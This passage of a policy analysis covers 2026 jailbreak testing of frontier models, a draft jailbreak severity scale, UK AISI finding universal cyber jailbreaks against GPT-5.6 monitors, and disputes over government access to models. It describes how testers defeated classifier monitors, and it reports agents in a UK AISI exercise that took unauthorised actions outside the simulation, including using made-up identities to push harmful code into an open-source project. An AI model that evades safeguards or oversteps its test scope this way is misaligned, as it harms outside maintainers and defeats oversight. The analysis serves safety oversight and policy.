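Anthropic also claims that researchers from CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and it does not quote a CAISI document, name the researchers, or state their access, the duration of testing or the number of jailbreaks. Anthropic gives CAISI's view in part of one sentence, without caveats, whereas three weeks earlier it had given UK AISI several paragraphs in the system card to describe a partial success and warn readers against over-interpreting it.

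The claim would be remarkable if accurate, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the export controls. CAISI's researchers would be calling the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, when the department had considered them too weak for the model to stay public. The government's decision to lift the controls gives the claim some support, since it would probably have kept them if CAISI had found the new safeguards easy to break. But Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, more staff and computing power for joint research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Any of these promises could have influenced the decision. They concern American agencies, and UK AISI did not get to test a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release.

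Resilient Cyber soon combined the two claims, writing that CAISI had "independently verified" the 99% figure. CAISI's researchers may have reproduced the figure in their tests, but Anthropic attributes to them only the general judgement that the safeguards are strong.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. On 30 June it announced that it was drafting a standard with Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, including Amazon, which had itself made a report of the kind the standard would be used to judge. It published an early version a few days later.

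The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are merely informational to CJS-4 for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for work at the level of a domain expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
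- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0.

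The reviewer adds up the scores to get an initial level, but if capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

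Anthropic illustrates the importance of capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging tool. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been high, because the attacker would have had a way into systems around the world that nobody else knew about. If a jailbreak led a model to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be 0 and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

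By this logic, Amazon's technique would probably also be CJS-0, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. Newspapers had printed the gist of the technique by mid-June, which would have raised its discoverability score, but that would make no difference without a capability gain. Anthropic has an interest in a low rating for the incident that shut down its product. The principle is still sensible, because a jailbreak does little harm if it only gives attackers what they could easily get elsewhere.

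A jailbreak's severity rating depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as available elsewhere. As developers release more capable models, attackers can get more from other sources, so the same jailbreak is rated less severe. If three companies released equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, each could say that a jailbreak of its own model gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from the other two. The reviewer also has to decide whether to score only the answers a researcher obtained or everything the technique could unlock. For Amazon's report, that choice could raise the rating from CJS-0 to something much higher.

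Reviewers may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when one answer is alarming enough by itself, when no quick repair exists, or when the jailbreak could be combined with other known weaknesses. For example, a jailbreak that found only the 2021 version of Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, so the option to raise its level is useful. The rule prevents a developer from lowering a high total, but not from giving low scores on each axis.

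CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Most of these resemble Anthropic's, but depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long agentic task, has no direct equivalent. UK AISI's results on Fable 5 varied with depth, as it succeeded quickly on single questions but only partially on agentic work. Anthropic's scale could capture this difference only indirectly, through capability gain or ease of weaponisation.

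CNAS also proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other developers' models and judge their severity before the government responds. That process would have tested Anthropic's main argument about Amazon's technique before the suspension instead of during it. Anthropic's draft does not appoint an independent scorer. Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors scoring their own flaws. It would prefer a standards group to own the scale, such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the objection is fair, given that Anthropic and the government had just spent more than two weeks disagreeing about a single jailbreak.

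## GPT-5.6: universal jailbreaks in every round of testing

In the GPT-5.6 system card, published with the general release on 9 July 2026, OpenAI reports that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of testing so far. This is probably the least favourable result from a government tester that OpenAI has published, and it does not appear in the card's opening summary. OpenAI had first given the models to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, after the US government asked it to begin with a limited preview.

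### What UK AISI found

The GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives all three the same "High" cybersecurity rating as GPT-5.5. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's layers of safeguards and added classifiers for Sol and Terra that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it. Refusal training also improved, and on difficult examples from real use, Sol followed the cyber policy 98.1% of the time, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5.5.

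UK AISI's testers still got past the safeguards. They worked in rounds, reporting jailbreaks that OpenAI then used to improve the system. They could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and they could see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. They often developed universal jailbreaks within hours. Some jailbreaks let the model complete long agentic tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its full ability on public tests of hacking skill, which fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that stronger models lose less ability when jailbroken.

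OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds there were, how many testers took part or which of the three models they attacked. It also reports no UK AISI results for the biological safeguards, so the institute may have failed to break them or may not have attacked them.

OpenAI writes that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that UK AISI reported. A year earlier it had written that seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent "were all patched". The new wording describes only an effort, so it would be true even if one of the jailbreaks still worked on launch day. OpenAI adds that UK AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. It deserves credit for publishing this prediction, which implies that the testers expected new attacks to succeed despite the fixes.

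Before GPT-5.6 launched, UK AISI repeatedly tested improved safeguards and broke them each time. A cycle of attack and repair would naturally end with a round in which the testers fail, but the model launched without one. For GPT-5.5, a technical fault had kept the institute from checking the fix.

### What the opening summary leaves out

OpenAI opens the card with the six most important things to know about the models, the fifth of which is about testing. OpenAI writes that it tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release. Experts and outside testers looked for gaps in diverse ways, it says, and it used over 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI writes, "we reproduce, mitigate and retest for them so that gaps are addressed".

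All of this may be accurate, but someone who reads only the summary learns that outsiders looked for gaps and that OpenAI closes the ones they find. A reader has to go to page 77 to learn that UK AISI, a government institute, found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. In the summary, OpenAI promises to reproduce, mitigate and retest what testers find, but in its passage on UK AISI it promises only to reproduce and mitigate.

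The second of the six points comes closer. In it, OpenAI says it is taking a more conservative approach "as we continue to strengthen the system against adaptive attacks". Readers who already knew UK AISI's result could take this as a reference to it, but few others would.

OpenAI claims that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure doesn't measure resistance to jailbreaks, because a well-disguised harmful request may still get past a stricter classifier. A developer can make a classifier block ten times as much by lowering its threshold, but much of the extra material will be harmless. OpenAI acknowledges this inconvenience and lets blocked users retry on a weaker model. On OpenAI's own set of difficult examples, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of the dangerous cyber material.

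OpenAI's summary had room to describe how much testing the company did, so it could have included UK AISI's result, the most important finding from outside testing of the safeguards.

### What changed after the preview

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* on 26 June 2026 and promised an updated version at general release. The two versions differ most in what they disclose about outside testers.

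| | Preview card, 26 June | Full card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Main points in the summary | Five | Six, with the new one on adaptive attacks |
| Contractors' attacks on the safeguards | No section | Four organisations, all findings mitigated |
| UK AISI's attacks on the safeguards | No section | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| UK AISI's tests of hacking ability | No section | Stronger than GPT-5.5 |
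| Dangerous cyber examples caught by monitoring | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for | The preview period | General availability |

In the preview card, OpenAI claimed more intensive safeguard testing than for any earlier release and mentioned external testers, but the card had no section on their findings. The contractors had been working for more than three weeks by then. OpenAI doesn't date UK AISI's rounds, so the institute may have reported its first jailbreaks after the preview began. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), a blog post OpenAI published the same day as the card, mentions "multiple weeks finding weaknesses" but doesn't describe any of them. The delay probably did little harm, since only a small group could use the models and OpenAI published a fuller account within two weeks.

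OpenAI also narrowed a claim about what the models can do. In the preview's safeguards chapter, it wrote that models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them "in real attacks". In the July version, it wrote that they are better at this than at "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The July wording does not rule out that a model could help a human attacker, or break into a badly defended target alone.

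UK AISI's capability tests may explain the change. OpenAI reports in the July card that Sol completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI kept the older, more reassuring wording in its opening summary.

### Four unnamed contractors

Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI doesn't name them in its account of this work, but says they were already familiar with its policies and safeguards from many earlier launches. That saves time, but OpenAI has also had many chances to train its defences against these testers' favourite techniques.

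The contractors attacked through a special connection that behaved like the public product but let them read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels live. OpenAI calls this access "unprecedented", although UK AISI's testers had already read the monitor's reasoning in 2025.

OpenAI writes that "all findings from this testing were mitigated before launch". This claim is broader than its statement about GPT-5.5, which covered only verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But OpenAI doesn't say how many findings there were, whether any was a universal jailbreak, who checked the fixes, or whether the contractors attacked the final configuration.

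OpenAI explains in more detail than before how it judges whether an attack is universal. As a rough filter, it first checks whether the attack produces policy-breaking output on several examples, grading the output with separate rubrics for cyber and biological risks. It then tries the attack on much longer tests such as CyberGym (a set of cybersecurity tasks) and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits.

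Suppose an attack gets forbidden answers to eight out of ten short questions, but the monitor always stops it by step 30 of a 200-step task. The attack would pass the first test but fail the second, so OpenAI would treat it as less urgent than one that keeps working for the whole task.

The reason is that OpenAI expects a model to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges to seriously help a hacker. It argues that if each exchange needs a separate jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises "exponentially". Whether it does depends on whether the attacker must start again after a block. Suppose each exchange independently has a 90% chance of getting through and the task takes 50 exchanges. An attacker who must start again after every block will need about 1,900 exchanges on average: (1/0.9⁵⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.1. An attacker who can go back one step and rephrase will need only about 56 (50 ÷ 0.9), and their effort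 will rise in proportion to the length of the task. Anthropic had noted in Fable 5's card that real attackers can rewind.

UK AISI seems to use "universal" much as OpenAI does in its second test. In *State of Jailbreaks*, one of the institute's researchers defined universal jailbreaks as those that let users carry out harmful processes requiring many interactions with the model. Some of the institute's GPT-5.6 jailbreaks worked on long agentic tasks, so they belonged to the class that OpenAI gives the highest priority to blocking.

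OpenAI says that the contractors' findings "were mitigated", but only that it had "worked to" mitigate UK AISI's, and UK AISI expected more jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. UK AISI may have reported its last jailbreaks too close to the launch for anyone to confirm the fixes. Its testers, who had their own automated attack method, may also be better at finding jailbreaks than the contractors.

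OpenAI's account of the contractors' testing covers only attacks they had already found, while its passage on UK AISI includes a prediction about future ones. The contractors may well have made the same prediction, but if so, OpenAI did not publish it. A government institute is probably in a better position than a paid contractor to insist on a caveat.

### One attack before and after a repair

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using several methods. The search used 700,000 A100-equivalent chip-hours, comparable to running 1,000 A100s for about a month. OpenAI took the best jailbreak it found and measured how many CyberGym tasks Sol could complete with it, in runs of up to hundreds of steps.

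| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, before extra repairs | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, after extra repairs | 0% |

On 1,000 tasks, these rates would mean 836, 830, 100 and 0 successes. The first two differ by only 6, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. Sol achieved the first rate with blocking off and no jailbreak. Unless OpenAI had also removed the model's refusals for that run, refusal training did little to stop it on these tasks, and nearly all the protection came from the systems around the model.

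Those systems cut the attack's success rate from 83.0% to 10.0%, a reduction of about 88%. The remaining 10% still mattered because OpenAI wants to stop people who attack many poorly defended targets and don't care which ones they break into, and such people could do a lot of damage with a method that works one time in ten.

The fall from 10.0% to 0% shows that OpenAI's repairs worked against this attack, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tasks, which OpenAI doesn't give. For example, if none of 300 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level.

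The zero is very weak evidence about new attacks, because OpenAI knew this attack when it designed the repairs. OpenAI could have tested the repairs against unfamiliar attacks by setting aside some of the jailbreaks from its search, designing the repairs without them, and then trying them. Or it could have repeated the whole search against the repaired safeguards and reported how much computing it took to find the next universal jailbreak. If the second search needed ten times as much as the first, the repairs would have made attacks much harder to find. OpenAI says it will keep searching while the models are in use, but it doesn't report results from either kind of test.

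UK AISI's rounds are the best public evidence on new attacks, and its testers found universal jailbreaks in every one. OpenAI had already reported the same four figures on 26 June, so it had made these repairs by then. It seems likely that at least one of the institute's rounds came later, in which case its testers broke safeguards that had scored perfectly against OpenAI's own best attack.

### The case for releasing anyway

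OpenAI writes in the July card that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make attackers "spend considerable time and effort" to find them. UK AISI often needed only hours to find one, so by OpenAI's own standard the release needs further justification.

Ordinary users can see when the product blocks an answer, which is a cruder version of the signal that testers get from live classifier labels, and nobody needs inside information to reuse a jailbreak that somebody else has found. Both points weaken the common objection that the hours are misleading because real attackers lack the testers' inside information. OpenAI could have shown how much the extra access mattered by also having a skilled team attack from ordinary accounts, but it reports no such test.

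OpenAI also relies on other barriers. It reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and can restrict, suspend or ban them. It doesn't say whether UK AISI's testers would have lost their accounts, or how quickly it catches real attackers. It had at least tested its enforcement for ChatGPT Agent on two days of red-team traffic. As with GPT-5.5, businesses that build on the model don't have to identify their individual users to OpenAI.

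Layers also protect less than they seem to if they fail on the same attacks. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of attacks and account review misses 20%. If the failures are unrelated, only 4% of attacks get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if account review depends on the monitor's flags, both could miss the same 20%. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together.

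The better argument is that GPT-5.6 was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even when jailbroken. OpenAI's cyber threat model centres on three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multibillion-dollar hack of the international banking system. OpenAI judges that existing attackers lack the skill, money and equipment for these, and that GPT-5.6 doesn't necessarily remove those obstacles. In OpenAI's most open-ended test, Sol found promising flaws in well-defended software but never built a complete working attack. It also failed to finish UK AISI's second simulated network, which had extra protections such as antivirus software on every machine.

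Later evidence supports this judgement. UK AISI built a harder simulated network with established defences, which took five months to design. 凤凰网's *英国监管机构：OpenAI最新GPT-6模型网络攻击能力实现“重大跃升”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed this challenge with its safeguards switched off, while OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra almost always succeeded. Because those later models succeeded, OpenAI can't reuse the argument for them.

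Even for GPT-5.6, the argument covers only the worst outcomes. OpenAI also designed the safeguards to stop moderately skilled people with few resources from attacking many weak targets. These attackers would gain most from a universal jailbreak that keeps the model's abilities intact. UK AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with poor security, if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. It cautioned that its simulations were smaller and simpler than real networks.

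Finally, OpenAI argues that broad access helps defenders find and fix flaws before stronger models make them easier to exploit. Vetted defenders could already get a less restricted version, and the preview had shown that a limited release was possible. But a vetting programme is likely to miss many small companies and volunteer programmers who also have flaws to fix, so the public release has a benefit of its own.

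Together, these arguments make the release defensible, mainly because of what the model couldn't do. They don't show that the safeguards could withstand a skilled attacker. As with GPT-5.5, the public card doesn't explain how much weight OpenAI's safety advisory group gave to UK AISI's results.

### Updates without a retest

OpenAI promised further work with UK AISI, "including additional testing of this model". By late August, it had not changed its passage on UK AISI. On 3 August OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, but these concern prompt injection and attempts to override a system's instructions, so they don't show whether UK AISI's cyber jailbreaks still worked.

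Three days later, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT. OpenAI's August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), says the company protected them with the safeguards it had developed for the July models, but doesn't report any new outside attacks on those safeguards. The new Sol followed the cyber policy on 99.9% of the difficult examples from real use, up from 98.1%. However, OpenAI had said in July that it must train and tune separate classifiers to read each model's internal activity, because that activity differs between models. It doesn't say whether it retrained the classifiers for the new Sol. If it did, UK AISI's July results come from a somewhat different set of safeguards than the one ChatGPT users had after the August release.

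UK AISI continued to test GPT-5.6 Sol for other purposes, in two exercises that could not show whether OpenAI's repairs worked. Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) reported that the institute found unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests with the misuse filters disabled. The institute later used Sol as a comparison in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a study of what models do on their own initiative. It turned off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers for that study.

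In late November, AISI's list of posts still had nothing on GPT-5.6's safeguards. The institute may have tested the repairs and told OpenAI privately what it found.

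## Claude Mythos 5.1: release without prior testing by the UK institute

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that the company had declined to let UK AISI test the model first, although it had given access to similar American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them.

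A developer that stops working with its toughest tester may get a better-looking system card without improving its safeguards. Apart from UK AISI's passage, the GPT-5.6 card reports outside attacks on the safeguards by only four contractors, and OpenAI had mitigated all of their findings. In the Fable 5 card, UK AISI was the only outside tester reported to have got past the safeguards on Fable 5 itself, since the other successes were against Opus 4.8.

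### What is confirmed and what is only reported

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 launches without a prior test by UK AISI | The launch is public; unnamed people told the Financial Times about the missing test |
| 24 September | The White House has asked developers to hold new models until a US review | Unnamed sources and a senior US official, quoted by Politico |
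| 11 October | The White House has dropped the request | The Telegraph |

The British government neither confirmed nor denied the first report. The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026). The newspaper's sources described concern inside the government and the institute.

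Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, so testing it would mainly have shown what the model can do. The public version, Fable 5.1, uses the same underlying model but blocks some of the work that Mythos 5.1 does for vetted researchers. The reports are about Mythos 5.1 and don't establish whether the institute attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards. Lack of access to Mythos 5.1 still makes Fable 5.1 harder to test, because the institute can't compare the answers that a jailbreak gets from Fable 5.1 with those that Mythos 5.1 gives.

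Ticong reports no reason from Anthropic. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but that doesn't by itself explain the lack of testing, because Mythos 5 was restricted in the same way and the institute did test it. One possible explanation, though only an inference, is that the US government had tightened its control in the meantime. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, citing CNBC, reported in August that the government now had to approve the partners in Project Glasswing and in OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. Officials called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. If Anthropic needed approval to add a company to Glasswing, it may have thought it also needed approval to give the model to a foreign government.

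*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Politico traced the September request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

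The official's account of the policy is hard to reconcile with the fact that UK AISI red-teamed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before their general release in the summer. Either American agencies had already finished reviewing those models, or the policy was newer than the official implied. If the policy did cover every new model, it also covered Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic may have been following it when it turned the institute away.

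*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wanted the American review to come first, a milder request than a ban. But developers rarely leave much time between finishing a model and releasing it. If the American review ends the day before launch, British testing starts after release. The British testers can then attack the model as ordinary customers, but it is too late to get weaknesses fixed before the public has access. Unless the developer helps, they also lose the live classifier scores and the exemption from account bans.

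It is less clear whether the companies complied. Kelly reports that neither responded to questions before publication. The article's subheading says that Anthropic "declined" to submit a model for the second time in a month, but the body describes a request from the White House.

### Whether access has resumed

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported, citing the Telegraph, that American developers could again give the British government early access to their AI models without coming into conflict with the Trump administration. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) relied on the same newspaper, so it does not independently confirm the report.

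Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The restriction may have lasted longer, because the White House could have made its request well before Politico learned of it. Mythos 5.1 had already launched without a British test more than three weeks earlier.

A developer with permission to share a model also doesn't have to share it. The institute did get OpenAI's newer models, and ran both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network. Those tests measured hacking ability, however, and may have taken place after release. As of 10 September, neither Anthropic nor the British government had disclosed whether the institute would get Mythos 5.1 later.

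### An accident in the institute's own tests

A few weeks before the Mythos 5.1 launch, a UK AISI exercise gave developers a reason to be more careful about what they handed over to the institute. In the exercise, held in late July, AI agents had to break into simulated networks. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber classifiers to measure their full ability and gave the agents live internet access to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions outside the simulation, and Mythos 5 was behind 17 of them. The most alarming was an attempt to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project, in which the agent made up identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

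GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions. OpenAI (2026) reports that UK AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not explicitly how they could use the open internet. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after the exercise began, and contained it within about an hour. It informed OpenAI on 3 August.

The accident could affect the institute's access to models, because its most informative tests require versions that developers would never give to the public. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for lowered safeguards or internet access, and how it agrees on the scope of tests. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment. Both responses are reasonable, but they could leave testers with less time or a more restricted version of the model.

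The accident is a poor explanation for excluding UK AISI in particular. Anthropic reportedly let similar American organisations test Mythos 5.1, so it had not stopped outside testing altogether. Private testers had accidents too. In an exercise run by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-5.5, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. Irregular had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site.

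Attacks on safeguards don't necessarily carry the same risk, because the classifiers stay on and many of the tests involve only questions and answers. The risk returns when testers check whether a jailbreak works on long agentic tasks. If it does, the model is attacking something, and the testers need to keep it inside the simulation.

### What developers have to allow and report

Paul Sandle reported in August 2026 that UK AISI's voluntary agreements cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The arrangement goes back to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where developers agreed to submit new models to the institute, according to a parliamentary committee quoted by Wired-Gov.

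American policy is less clear. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", came ten days before the directive that took Fable 5 offline. The order provided for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. It also said this would not become a "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. When the White House asked OpenAI in late June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI executives said the voluntary process did not exist yet.

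By early August, US officials were meeting technology leaders to finalise the process, which would cover only closed models, those whose developers keep tight control of them (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026). The government had still not published the framework on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report, so outsiders could not check the rules that might decide whether UK AISI gets a model. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

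CAISI's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and are separate from the order. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Such memoranda are usually not legally binding.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model, including "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It doesn't require the developer to give any particular tester access. A developer can probably meet the reporting duty by describing the testers who took part, without mentioning a former tester that no longer does.

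SB 53 also prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. This gives precise claims more legal weight than vague ones. A developer that writes that it blocked every jailbreak, knowing that one still works, may be breaking the law, while a claim that it "worked to" block them is much harder to prove false.

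The law has two gaps that matter for the cases of 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, but it includes cyber attacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A jailbreak that helps a hacker who directs the model throughout may therefore fall outside the definition. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer.

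The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring outside tests. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it in 2025. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They can use any qualified evaluator, so a developer could replace UK AISI with a private firm and still comply. The evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office, and signatories promise the public at most a summary.

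The EU's AI Act underlies the code. It lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers, which apply to models on the European market. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so it may have been outside their scope, even though the public model built on the same system was not.

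### Parliament's report and the institute's letter

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed the gap in British testing in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee praises the institute's work but notes that the institute is not a regulator. It writes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

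The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. The second gap is the lack of statutory powers for model access, and the third is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee also wants evidence of safety before release and a power to restrict or halt deployment.

These powers would solve different problems. A right of access might have helped with Mythos 5.1, but it would not have been enough for GPT-5.5, where UK AISI had access and still couldn't check the repair. A duty to have the repair verified before release would have solved that problem. Neither power would have changed much for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released even though the institute had found jailbreaks. Only a power to delay the release would have let the government act on the institute's findings, and it is far from obvious that the government should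 have used it.

On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The next day Burnham read two passages of the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), both about the pace of AI development, to a parliamentary committee. In one, the directors warn that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stress that they are highly uncertain.

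Burnham then set out four principles, including independent verification. Under this principle, outside experts, possibly embedded within the companies, should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively. In the transcript, which the chair of the business committee published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister credited both the institute and conversations with AI companies, including Anthropic, for the intervention. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" but did not say, when setting them out, whether the law would require developers to admit the experts.

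Byrne also said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If the company decides what an embedded expert may publish, the public could have little to read even when the expert has excellent access.

### The case against compulsory access

The hardest objection to answer is that Britain may have little power to enforce such a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most leading models. Britain could require testing before a developer sells a model to British customers, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to them. Developers of other models might respond by delaying their release in Britain, and the institute would still not see the models before Americans did.

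A British law could also force a developer to choose which government to defy. If the US government asked it to withhold a model and the British government ordered it to hand the model over, an American company would probably defy the British government. The September dispute ended, as far as is known, because the White House changed its mind. A British statute might have helped in that negotiation or made the White House less willing to give way.

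Compulsion might also make the institute's access less useful. The close contact that both companies' staff had with government testers in 2025 was voluntary. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to write one that makes engineers explain where they think the weak points are. A company facing a possible ban on its product would have good reason to let its lawyers answer the institute's questions. This objection is strongest against giving one body the power both to demand a model and to block it, and weaker against a right of access alone, which could serve as a minimum while the closer cooperation stayed voluntary.

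According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, an earlier government plan would have put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by existing expert regulators. That approach makes sense where a regulator can supervise the user, such as a hospital or a bank, but it doesn't work for jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and no regulator supervises them.

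The government has since become more open to legislation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sandle in August 2026 that ministers would look at regulation if circumstances changed. On 23 September, a day before Politico's report, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Security is another concern. Ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If Britain can demand a version of a model without safeguards, the others can reasonably ask for the same, and each copy or connection creates another chance of theft or an accident like the one in July. Developers could reduce the risk by hosting the tests on their own computers, but they could then watch the testers at work.

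Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it help develop private British testing firms, which the national accreditation service could certify, and do more research on problems such as tracing the actions of AI agents. This would make the institute useful even when a developer refuses it access. The access problem would remain, though, because a certified firm would also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

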